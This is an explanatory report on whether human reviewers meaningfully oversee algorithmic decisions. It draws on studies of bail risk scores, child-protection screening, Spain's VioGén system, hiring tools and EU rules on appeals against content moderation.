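| PSA recommendation and judge's decision | Cases, PSA withheld | Cases, PSA shown | New arrests, PSA withheld | New arrests, PSA shown |
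|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release; judge released without bail | 13.3% | 18.0% | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| Release; judge set cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% | 14.0% | 14.8% |
| Not release; judge released without bail | 5.0% | 5.6% | 17.4% | 15.9% |
| Not release; judge set cash bail | 29.0% | 30.3% | 23.1% | 23.9% |

Judges who saw the PSA still set cash bail for 72% of the defendants it recommended releasing, compared with 80% when judges didn't see it. Seeing the PSA also raised the share of all defendants released without bail from 18.3% to 23.6%, far more than chance would explain. About 17% of defendants had a new arrest when judges saw the PSA and 16% when they didn't, a gap that chance could easily produce.

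The table doesn't show whether the harsh overrides were right. Where the PSA recommended release, defendants with cash bail had more new arrests than those without, even though some of those with bail spent time in jail. Judges may have noticed real signs of danger in the police officer's account of the arrest, which the PSA does not use. Or the bail may have done harm, for example if some defendants lost their jobs because they spent a few weeks in jail.

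The researchers had an unusual way to separate these explanations in Utah, because judges there made the first decision from a file, without a hearing. They obtained the same files, including the officers' written accounts, and used a language model to turn the text into data. They could then compare defendants whose files looked alike but who received different decisions. The comparison is valid only if nothing outside the file both affected the decision and predicts a new arrest. That assumption is more plausible in Utah than in a courtroom where the judge has watched the defendant speak.

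Imai and colleagues also question the use of risk alone as a guide to who needs bail. They sort defendants into four types:

- *safe*: no new arrest with or without cash bail;
- *preventable*: a new arrest only without cash bail;
- *backlash*: a new arrest only with cash bail;
- *hopeless*: a new arrest either way.

A risk score predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again if released without bail. It therefore gives the same high rating to "preventable" defendants, whose arrest bail would prevent, and "hopeless" defendants, who would be arrested again either way. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant without bail may be right even if police later arrest him again, because bail might not have prevented the arrest. Each defendant gets only one decision, so nobody can observe his type, and researchers have to estimate the effects of bail across groups.

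Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the court research as a whole that risk scores have had at most a modest effect on decisions. Earlier simulations had suggested larger effects. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found in one simulation that an algorithm could cut pretrial crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. Those figures depend on the algorithm making the decisions, but in real courts judges make them and often disagree with the algorithm.

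### Call workers who saw wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score calculated from public records to help decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Some time after introducing the tool, the county discovered that a technical fault had miscalculated some of the inputs, so workers had seen wrong scores in some cases. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether workers could tell when a score was wrong.

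Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had information from the call itself, which the fault didn't affect.

This is good evidence that staff can catch a faulty score, but the errors were often mild, so the study shows little about how staff would respond to a wildly wrong one. The study also counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the model should have produced, but a correctly calculated score can still be a bad guide to whether a child is in danger.

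De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool neither narrowed nor widened racial disparities significantly. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites another study of the county, by Cheng and colleagues, in which workers reduced the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. The two findings are compatible because workers' decisions can be more equal than the algorithm's would have been, but no more equal than they were before the tool was introduced.

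### A child protection trial with better outcomes

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar tool on 4,681 cases in another county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate, and they had only minutes for each. For a random set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would place a child in foster care within two years. Using the score was voluntary, and the teams looked at it in at least 73% of those decisions.

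To measure harm, Grimon and Mills linked the cases to statewide hospital records. This avoids the problem of selective labels, because hospitals record children's injuries whether or not anyone investigated the family. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families as before.

The teams achieved this by shifting investigations towards children who later proved to be at greater risk of harm, not by investigating the highest-scoring cases more often. Their notes suggest this happened because the score summarised the family's history, so they could spend more of the discussion on what had changed, such as who was now living in the home. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where workers said they were unsure.

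Grimon and Mills suggest that the workers were judging how much good a visit would do, while the score measured risk. A family with a long record may score 19, but another visit may add little if investigators already know the family well. A family that scores 9 but has just taken in a violent relative may need a visit urgently. Imai and colleagues draw the same distinction between "preventable" and "hopeless" cases.

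The trial compared workers who had the tool with workers who didn't. It had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, which would have been neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated the effect of automation by calculating limits on how well the algorithm could have done by itself, and by testing whether a rule forcing an investigation above a certain score would have helped. By both methods, workers with the tool probably did better than the algorithm would have, and placed fewer Hispanic and low-income families under investigation.

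The fall in hospital admissions is the strongest finding because it comes from random assignment. The claim that workers were right to depart from the scores is weaker because it depends on the assumptions behind the two estimates. The results on race are weaker still. Gaps in harm between groups of children roughly halved, but this could be due to chance, and only 4% of the children were Black.

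### College advisers and admissions officers

In some settings, the algorithm makes no recommendation that staff can clearly override. At Georgia State University, software flagged students at risk of dropping out, and advisers decided what help to offer. In a trial with 1,037 students, those with specially trained advisers had grades 0.16 points higher after four years and a graduation rate 7% higher after six. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, asked how much the advisers' own knowledge contributed.

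One study compared students who looked the same in the university's data but received different help. If an adviser's choice of help was still linked to how these students fared, the adviser may have known something the data left out. Five types of help showed such a link, and they made up about two-thirds of the advisers' actions. The advisers' notes mention money trouble, career plans and personal problems, none of which was available to the software.

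Schechtman and colleagues make clear that passing the test does not prove advisers' expertise. Help that works for everybody would also be linked to better results, even if advisers assigned it at random. With 20 types of help, about one could pass by chance. Georgia State also ran the trial alongside ten other institutions, none of which saw significant benefits, so something about its staff or students may have mattered more than the design.

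Lee and colleagues studied 19,545 applications to a selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models that were about equally accurate but gave more than 70% of applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, without being told how far the models disagreed. If officers relied on the score, applicants assigned the higher of their two scores should have had a better chance of admission.

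On average, the more favourable of the two models' scores didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the scores were far apart. So the officers protected applicants from an arbitrary difference between models. They may have weighed the score sensibly against essays and references, or they may have ignored it. The experiment can't show which they did. It also can't show whether they chose well, because there is no agreed right answer about whom to admit.

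### Where overrides help and where they hurt

Good overrides seem to require extra information, but that information isn't enough on its own. Every bail judge in the mid-Atlantic city got the same kind of report, with details the algorithm didn't use, and most made worse decisions with it. In child protection, the extra facts bore directly on the decision, and a team had to discuss them and write them down. Those steps may have filtered out weak impressions, although Grimon and Mills did not randomise whether people worked in teams.

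The quality of the score matters just as much. The mid-Atlantic city built its tool from local records, updated it several times, and got results close to those of a much more sophisticated model, so a judge would need a very good reason for an override to improve on the score. The Wisconsin recommendations were too harsh, which left judges more to correct. A score can also accurately predict something other than what officials have to decide. The child protection tool predicted foster care, but the teams had to decide whether a visit would help, so they had good reason to depart from an accurate prediction.

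Officials can follow or override a score because of incentives unrelated to its accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Afterwards they returned to their earlier behaviour, and misconduct hardly changed. A lower override rate can therefore mean that officials are more afraid of blame.

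A recommendation can also protect an official who wants to be lenient. In Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, apparently because judges risked less by making them. Something similar may have happened in Virginia, which introduced risk scores for sex offenders to allow longer sentences, but sentences fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges politically if the person later reoffended.

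Feedback is the least tested of the possible explanations. Like an underwriter, a bail judge can find out that she was too lenient, but not that she was too strict. This could teach her to be too harsh, and the weaker judges' reaction to another defendant's arrest fits this. In laboratory studies, people predicted reoffending better when they learned immediately whether each guess was right. But seeing results may not be enough. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which the managers who overrode a test's recommendations most often ended up with worse hires, even though managers can presumably see how their recruits turn out.

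## Making reviewers able to disagree with the system

Staff who have useful information and the power to overrule a system can still end up approving whatever it recommends. This has happened to police officers in Spain, employment advisers in Poland and hiring managers in Britain, partly because of how their employers organised the work.

### How review becomes a formality

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely she is to suffer it again. An officer interviews her and marks each of 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which determines the police protection she gets. The Interior Ministry launched VioGén in July 2007, and by January 2025 it had produced more than 7.1 million assessments, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's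 *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the order that created its successor.

Officers leave the software's risk level unchanged about 95% of the time. The EDPS credits this figure to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, but Eticas took it from a 2014 study. Officials gave the same figure ten years later in a New York Times investigation, which The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

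The 95% may overstate how often officers agreed with the software. In the version used until 2024, officers could raise the risk level but not lower it, according to a research poster by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues. If that rule already applied in 2014, some officers who left a level alone may have thought it too high. An officer could also get a higher level by marking a doubtful indicator as present, and that wouldn't count as an override.

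Low ratings were sometimes badly wrong. The Interior Ministry's figures show that 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk later reported further harm. A judicial review examined 98 killings of women whom police had assessed, and 55 of them had been rated at negligible or low risk. (Some later accounts give this as 55 of 247, but 247 is the number of assessed women killed since 2007, not the number of cases in the review.)

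Those 55 deaths don't prove that the ratings were useless, because most assessed women probably had low ratings. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by Eticas, reports that only one in seven women who asked the police for protection in 2021 received it. But an officer's doubts could have helped most in these cases, since officers were free to raise the rating.

Several conditions made officers less likely to do so. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that few police staff have training in gender-based violence, and Eticas cites a suggestion that officers question the score less when their workload grows. The ministry dismissed the audit because it rested on only 31 interviews, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. That objection is fair for the audit's percentages about women's experiences,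 but the 95% figure doesn't come from those interviews.

Spain's new system, VioGén-2, took effect on 30 June 2025. It has four risk levels, from low to extreme, each with compulsory protection measures, according to the official bulletin for May 2026, *Datos estadísticos* (2026). So the software can no longer rate a woman as facing no appreciable risk. In *AI that suggests solutions*, Sanz Gallardo (2026) adds that officers must now collect contextual information in interviews. She still relies on the old 95% figure, so it is unclear whether officers now disagree with the software more often.

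Until 2019, employment offices in Poland used a profiling system that sorted people by data such as age, education and work history. Advisers had the heavy workloads and poor training described earlier, and they also saw the results in a form that made it hard to judge whether a category suited the person. The local managers who discouraged or banned overrides feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The EDPS gives no override rate for Poland, but even a very low rate would not show that advisers agreed with the categories.

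On 31 March 2026 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, published *Recruitment rewired*, based on conversations with more than 30 employers that use automated tools in hiring. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. But the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions.

A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Under the legal test described earlier, the rejections of the red candidates are solely automated, even though she clicked the button and may have reviewed other candidates properly.

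The number of applications explains much of this. In an example from the ICO's *Key findings*, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Spending five minutes on each would take 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks, and the company probably bought the tool to avoid that work.

Surveys of employers are more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites one in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight at all. But some of the 84% could be counting a glance and a click as a check. The ICO's own evidence also has limits, because the regulator did not audit the employers, who had volunteered to talk to it and may well be more careful than the rest.

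### What happens when people can adjust a recommendation

People sometimes fail to correct a system for reasons other than workload and fear. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova summarise an experiment they ran in autumn 2021 at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, to test how well people correct recommendations. They asked 292 students to predict how well other people had done in a maths test, using short personal profiles. The students could get an estimate from either a statistical model or another person.

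The researchers chose human estimates that were almost identical to the model's. They also told the students that both sources were equally accurate, with an average error of 15 to 20 percentiles. Any difference in how the students treated the two sources therefore had to come from the label.

When students had to accept the estimate unchanged, they chose the algorithm over the human 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the estimate raised that share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They adjusted the algorithm's estimates less often than the human's.

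The students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did adjust estimates with large errors, they tended to change them by less. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the students failed as an emergency brake. One likely reason is that they had only the profile to go on. If someone with an unpromising profile did very well in the test, a low estimate would be badly wrong but look reasonable to anyone reading that profile.

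The model in this experiment came from Dietvorst and colleagues. In a related study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even if only slightly, and they performed better as a result.

These findings are compatible because their baselines differ. In Dietvorst's experiments, people who rejected the algorithm used their own forecasts, which were worse. Sele and Chugunova's result is about how adjustment affects a recommendation that someone has already accepted. A lender whose underwriters ignore the score could therefore gain by letting them adjust it a little. If they already follow the score, letting them adjust it will probably reduce accuracy unless they have new information.

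A cap on adjustments limits the damage from bad ones, but it also blocks the large correction that a missing credit limit might require. A lender could let underwriters make small adjustments freely and ask for a document to support anything larger.

### Judging a case before seeing the score

Seeing the score first may influence how a reviewer interprets everything else. Sanz Gallardo argues that VioGén's risk level acts as an anchor, affecting how officers understand warning signs and the woman's account. One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the score. People did better this way in experiments that Green cites, and the EDPS notes that some radiology departments already encourage it.

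Recording the first judgement also lets managers see how much a reviewer defers to the system. Suppose an underwriter judges 100 applications before seeing the score, and his decisions differ from it on 20. If he then changes his decision to match the score in 19 of those 20, his review adds almost nothing. The score may be the better guide, so switching isn't wrong in itself, but he should be able to explain what changed his mind.

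The method takes longer because the reviewer must work through each case from the beginning, and the EDPS suggests it only for tasks that aren't urgent. The method also can't correct a reviewer's poor judgment. Most of the bail judges in the earlier study used their extra information badly, and they might have done so even without seeing a score.

### Showing uncertainty and reasons

The EDPS recommends that systems show how confident they are in each output and explain how they reached it. But explanations can backfire, as Green warned. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for hypothetical patients, sometimes with a machine's recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices were significantly less accurate.

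Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce overreliance, and that people value them most when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and money is at stake. But Bansal and colleagues (2021), whom the EDPS also cites, found that explanations can increase overreliance.

An explanation probably helps most when the reviewer can check it against something. "High risk because of heavy credit use" sounds convincing but gives an underwriter nothing to verify. If the explanation is "Credit limit missing; highest balance of $2,500 used instead," she knows which document to ask for.

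Confidence figures can help a reviewer decide where to spend time, but they cover only the uncertainty the model can measure. A model that fills in a missing credit limit with a plausible figure may assign high confidence to the resulting score. Reviewers also don't always need a warning. In the earlier experiment, admissions officers gave little weight to arbitrary differences between scores, although nobody had told them how far the models disagreed.

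### Choosing which cases to review

Sending people fewer cases gives them more time for each. If the selection is good, it also gives them more errors to find. Suppose one output in 200 is wrong and a reviewer handles 40 cases a day. She will see about one error in a five-day week, and the EDPS warns that people become less vigilant when errors are this rare. If the system instead sends her cases in which one output in ten is wrong, she will see about four errors a day.

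A system hands over unusual cases only if somebody builds in a rule for it, though designers sometimes assume it will do so by itself. The EDPS gives the example of a benefits system that alerts an official when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. Such a conflict is a good reason for a review because the official can ask for a payslip and find out which figure is right.

Difficulty alone is a weaker reason, as the car loan experiment suggested. Lisanne Bainbridge observed in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate what they can and leave people an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks.

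A queue of flagged cases will miss errors in files that look ordinary, so a lender should also have underwriters review a random sample of the rest. The EDPS suggests larger samples where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Sampling can reveal a fault in the model, but it doesn't protect each applicant, because it usually finds mistakes after the decision has taken effect and people outside the sample get no review.

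### Testing attention with known errors

Threat Image Projection helps airport security staff stay alert when real threats are rare. It adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught or missed each one. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to test whether reviewers' input is meaningful.

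A lender could show underwriters a wrong score on some files and count how often they object. It should also count how often they object to correct scores, because someone who rejected every score would catch every planted error. Small tests are unreliable. An underwriter who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could have a true success rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If the underwriter catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%.

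When reviewers are tested with planted scoring errors, somebody must restore the correct score before the decision takes effect, or the test could harm an applicant. The planted errors should also resemble real ones. An underwriter may spot a score of 350 on an excellent file but miss one that is 30 points too low. The EDPS warns that flawed algorithms often make subtle errors. The miscalculated scores in Allegheny County were an accidental test of this kind.

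Planted errors can also serve as training. According to research cited by the EDPS, people who experience a system's failures during training show less automation bias afterwards.

### Time for each case

Some questions take reviewers longer than others. In an example from the EDPS, a person can quickly confirm that a photo shows somebody driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. Social media moderators often have only seconds to assess a post that software has flagged. Research on aviation suggests that time pressure worsens automation bias, because people stop looking for evidence against the computer's answer.

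This research doesn't show how many minutes reviewers need for each case. The social workers in the child protection trial had only minutes per family and still used the score well, while most bail judges did badly in hearings of about the same length. A manager could find a suitable time by trying several limits and comparing how many planted errors reviewers catch under each. The ICO asks organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time.

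Even reviewers with plenty of time may not check cases properly if targets are based on volume. Under Robodebt, a scheme that Australia used from 2016 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments, many employees processed automated debt notices without properly reviewing them. Their managers' targets were based on the number of notices issued, not on their accuracy.

### Protecting staff who disagree

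A reviewer who overrules a system takes a personal risk, because she may have to explain herself if the system was right. If she accepts a wrong recommendation, she can blame the software. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) therefore says that staff can exercise real control only if they don't fear consequences, stated or implied, for overriding the system.

Formal permission to disagree with a system may not be enough, because reviewers may give the answer they believe their employer wants even when no rule requires it. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Some participants received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They did not tend to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and they tended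 to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

Paperwork can also discourage disagreement. The ICO wants organisations to log every override with its reasons, much as lenders do with reason codes. But if reviewers have to write an explanation only when they disagree, busy reviewers have a reason to agree. Eticas recommended that Spanish officers add their own written justification to every VioGén score. Requiring a sentence whether reviewers agree or disagree would make both choices take the same effort, although reviewers might soon paste in the same sentence every time.

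Reviewers also need some independence from people who benefit from a particular result. The ICO expects them to be independent, to have reporting lines that reflect this, and to be able to influence senior managers. A manager whose bonus depends on the system's speed shouldn't judge whether its reviewers override it too often.

### Adding a second reviewer

An organisation can have two people check the same case, either in turn or separately. If the second reviewer sees the first one's decision, she can spot a gap in the reasoning, but she may also defer to the decision. Where this risk matters, the EDPS favours independent assessments, in which neither reviewer knows what the other decided.

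If two reviewers each miss 40% of wrong scores, both will miss only 16% when their mistakes are unrelated, but the pair will still miss 40% when the second always accepts the first one's decision. The real figure will usually be in between, because two people who read the same file can miss the same error, especially if both have seen the score. The second reviewer, like the first, should therefore make a judgement before seeing the score.

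Two independent reviews cost at least twice as much as one, and somebody has to settle the disagreements. The case for them also rests more on reasoning than on measured results. A lender could start by having a second reviewer independently assess a random sample of cases to see how often its underwriters disagree. An agency deciding whether to remove a child from home might reasonably want two reviews every time.

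### Checking a design against twelve wrong assumptions

In its 2025 paper, the EDPS lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers wrong. They make a useful checklist for the lender in the earlier example, whose underwriters review applicants scoring from 660 up to 700.

| Wrong assumption | What the lender could check |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers planned for | Have the applicants or the credit bureau's data changed since the lender built the model? |
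| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Does a missing credit limit trigger a review even if the score is below 660? |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | How often do underwriters change their minds after seeing the score? |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | How many results would differ if the underwriters stayed at home? |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | Can an underwriter approve an applicant at 672 without asking a manager? |
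| People and machines work better together | Do the underwriters' decisions beat the score alone? |
| Reviewers have the right tools to override | Does an override take many more steps than accepting the score? |
| Explanations improve oversight | Do underwriters catch more planted errors with explanations than without? |
| Reviewers can make up for a faulty system | Did the lender test the model properly before relying on underwriters to catch its mistakes? |
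| Reviewers know what to do | Do written rules explain when to overrule a score? |
| Reviewers are able to do the task | Do they have enough time, expertise and rest? |
| Reviewers will have suitable intentions | Do their targets reward speed or the number of loans? |

An organisation shouldn't take these assumptions for granted, but some hold in particular cases. In the child protection trial, for example, people and software probably worked better together.

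### Who takes the blame when review fails

Madeleine Elish, whose work the EDPS cites, worries that human operators can become "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the operator may take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish argues that people perform badly when they have to take over at the last minute in an emergency. She points to Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had disrupted the airspeed readings, and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in a situation for which they had too little training, and they failed to correct a stall.

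Sometimes both the human supervisor and the system's design are at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. US investigators found that the driver's distraction kept her from acting in time and that Uber's design did too little to make sure she was paying attention.

After a failure, the European Data Protection Supervisor wants organisations to examine the alerts, procedures and training before they blame the operator. Similarly, if a hiring manager with 10,000 applications to review wrongly rejects someone, her employer could find out whether other managers with the same workload would have caught the mistake. If most of them would have missed it too, disciplining her won't prevent similar mistakes.

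## Building appeals against content moderation decisions

Platforms depend on appeals to find many of their moderation mistakes. Suppose a nurse posts a photo on Instagram showing how to check a breast for lumps. A classifier scores the photo as adult nudity, and Instagram removes it. Instagram's rules allow nudity for health education, so the removal is a mistake, and the nurse can show this with the hospital leaflet she took the picture from.

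### The parts of an appeal

The nurse first needs a notice that identifies the post and the rule. If the notice says only that she broke the community standards, she has to guess what went wrong. If it says "adult nudity", she knows she has to show a medical purpose.

She also needs space to explain and a way to attach the leaflet. Without them, the reviewer sees only the photo and caption that the classifier already scored.

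Someone who did not make the first decision should review the appeal. Running the same classifier on the same photo will give the same result, and a moderator who rechecks her own removal has a reason to defend it.

A deadline matters because posts lose their value quickly. If the photo belongs to a screening campaign that ends on Friday, a correct ruling next month helps the nurse little.

If a user wins an appeal over a photo that Instagram removed, the remedy should undo all the consequences of the removal. Platforms often record a "strike" for each violation and suspend accounts that collect too many, so Instagram should delete the strike as well as restore the photo. Even then, the photo may return under its original date, where few followers will see it.

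Finally, the platform has to give feedback to the classifier or to the people who maintain it. Otherwise the software may remove the same photo when another nurse posts it.

Many people never reach a reviewer. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed a moderation decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who didn't appeal didn't know how, and others didn't expect a reply. Those who did appeal complained that platforms gave no instructions, never replied, or involved no human.

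### What the platform has to tell the user

In the EU, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) entitles the nurse to a statement of reasons no later than the day the restriction starts. The statement must give the ground for the decision, the facts behind it, any use of automation, where and for how long the restriction applies, and the ways to challenge it.

In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Most appeals therefore depend on how a company interprets rules that it wrote and can change.

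Article 17 also covers demotion if the platform lowers a post because it considers the post illegal or against its rules, but it doesn't cover a low position that results from ordinary ranking. The nurse can't tell the two apart. If her photo gets 40 views instead of her usual 2,000, Instagram may have demoted it or her followers may have lost interest, and without a notice she has no decision to appeal.

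In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had breached Article 17 by limiting the visibility of Dutch researcher Danny Mekić's account without giving him adequate reasons. He had to discover the restriction himself before he could sue, and most users would probably never have noticed it.

Notices can also be too vague to use. In *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, Ströbele Romero (2026) reports that Meta has suspended the accounts of individuals and organisations without a clear explanation. Critics accuse the company of censorship because many of the accounts are queer or progressive. A specific reason would help account holders appeal and help outsiders judge whether the accusation is right.

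### Who has to read an internal complaint

Article 20 gives the nurse at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. The text, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the platform to reverse a wrong decision "without undue delay" and to give the complainant a reasoned answer. It sets no fixed deadline, whereas the Platform Work Directive sets a two-week limit.

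Under the same article, qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". This could require a person to read every complaint, or only require staff to supervise software that processes them. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2024) finds the first reading natural but thinks the wording allows the second, and warns that reading every complaint could take an enormous amount of labour.

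The appeal figures allow a rough estimate of that labour. Users contested 165 million decisions in about two years, or some 226,000 a day across all platforms. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 940 people working eight-hour shifts every day, and at five minutes about 2,350. That many reviewers would be expensive, but far fewer than the 7,000 needed to spend one minute on each original decision at just eight platforms. The largest companies could probably afford it, although a better appeal process would attract more appeals.

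The looser reading would let a platform comply with Article 20 even if nobody looked at the nurse's leaflet. This matters because Meta says it checks appeals automatically, according to taz's *Zensur auf Meta-Plattformen*. Meta could argue that it meets the requirement if staff supervise that process closely and read the difficult cases, but the argument is much weaker if software rejects complaints by itself and staff see only monthly totals.

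Martha Dimitratou runs Repro Uncensored, a group that documents online censorship. She accepts that a first suspension may be a technical error, but says she sees intent when a platform refuses to restore the account on appeal. That inference is doubtful if software also handles the appeal, since two related systems can easily make the same mistake. Meta denies targeting particular groups.

Publicity sometimes helps get a decision reversed after an appeal has failed. Meta refused to restore the accounts of two German creators, who had about 390,000 and 820,000 followers, but reinstated them after further appeals and public pressure. The nurse has no such audience, so she depends more on the official process.

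### How often platforms reverse themselves

About 30% of internal appeals across all platforms succeed, which has led to nearly 50 million reversals. PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* reports that users challenged 16 million removals by Meta and TikTok in the second half of 2024 and won 35% of the time, which comes to 5.6 million restored items.

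A Commission spokesperson cited those reversals as evidence that the DSA protects speech. The reversals show that appeals help many people, but also that Meta and TikTok, by their own later judgement, wrongly removed millions of items in six months.

Platforms must publish how many complaints they receive, how long they typically take to decide them, and how many decisions they reverse. A low reversal rate could mean that a platform makes few mistakes, or that its reviewers approve whatever the classifier did. It could also mean that appealing is easy, so more people with weak cases try. Reversal rates are therefore a poor way to rank platforms unless an outsider rechecks a sample of the appeals the platforms rejected.

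### Meta's missing text box

In October 2025 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Until recently, users could neither explain why they were appealing nor provide evidence, according to The Brussels Times. A person whose Facebook page Meta had blocked, for example, couldn't attach a document to prove that the page was hers.

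Meta faced a possible fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover and offered to change its forms. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made the offer legally binding and gave Meta four months to carry it out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta will add a text box where users can explain their complaint and let them attach up to three files.

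The commitments also simplify reporting illegal content. Users will reach the form in two clicks instead of 11 to 20 and will be able to choose a category such as fraud without giving a legal argument. Meta will remove prompts that urge people to consult a lawyer before they report. A Meta spokesperson quoted in Fakti.bg's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram* said the changes followed "constructive discussions" and would give EU users more detailed ways to appeal.

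The nurse will be able to send her leaflet, but the published commitments don't settle who will read it. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who examines the evidence and what part automation plays, and she wants the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. She told Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, that her group had recorded more than 700 reports across Europe that year, over 360 of them from EU countries. (People chose to contact the group, so its count can't show how common wrongful suspensions are.)

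The Commission also told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of its investigation did not mean it had found Meta fully compliant with the rules on reporting. It can open new proceedings, but in early December 2026 it had none under way on Meta's moderation and complaint procedures.

### What users want from an appeal

An appeal form may not make people feel that a platform has treated them fairly. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that compared several designs for appealing an unfavourable decision with having no appeal. None of the designs made people see the decision-making as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made them feel more in control.

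The scenarios were hypothetical, and the outcome stayed bad for people whatever they wrote. The experiment suggests that a chance to speak is little comfort to someone who loses anyway. It can't show how people feel after an appeal they could have won, or whether an explanation helps reviewers catch mistakes. The second question matters more to the nurse, who mainly wants her photo back.

Many people used their appeals to defend the post, but they also criticized the inconsistency of moderation, the use of automation, and the aim of moderating content. A reviewer who can only restore or reject one post can't act on those broader complaints, so a platform that wants to learn from them has to send them to the people who write its rules.

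Many users also didn't know what would persuade a reviewer. Vaccaro and her co-authors therefore suggested "scaffolding" the appeal with a form that shows which information counts. Instagram could ask the nurse whether the photo has a medical purpose and where it came from, instead of giving her an empty box. A later design study, *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), found that affected users wanted representation, communication and compassion. A better form can provide these only in part.

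### A trial of a more demanding appeal

Extra questions can discourage people from appealing, and some designers intend this. On Reddit, volunteer moderators run each community and handle appeals from the people they ban. They permanently banned more than 4.9 million users in 2021, so even if only 5% had appealed, volunteers would have had about 250,000 appeals to read, many of them abusive.

*AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) describes an appeal process, designed with moderators, in which banned users answer questions about their past behaviour and their understanding of the community's rules. Moderators see an appeal only after the user has answered. They can then talk to the user directly, and they make every decision themselves.

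The researchers tested the process for four months in r/pics, a community of more than 29 million users, randomly assigning appellants to it or to Reddit's normal process. About 70% of those in the new process gave up, including 91% of those who had used toxic language. Moderators therefore had to read only 30% of the appeals, but granted roughly as many as in the control group.

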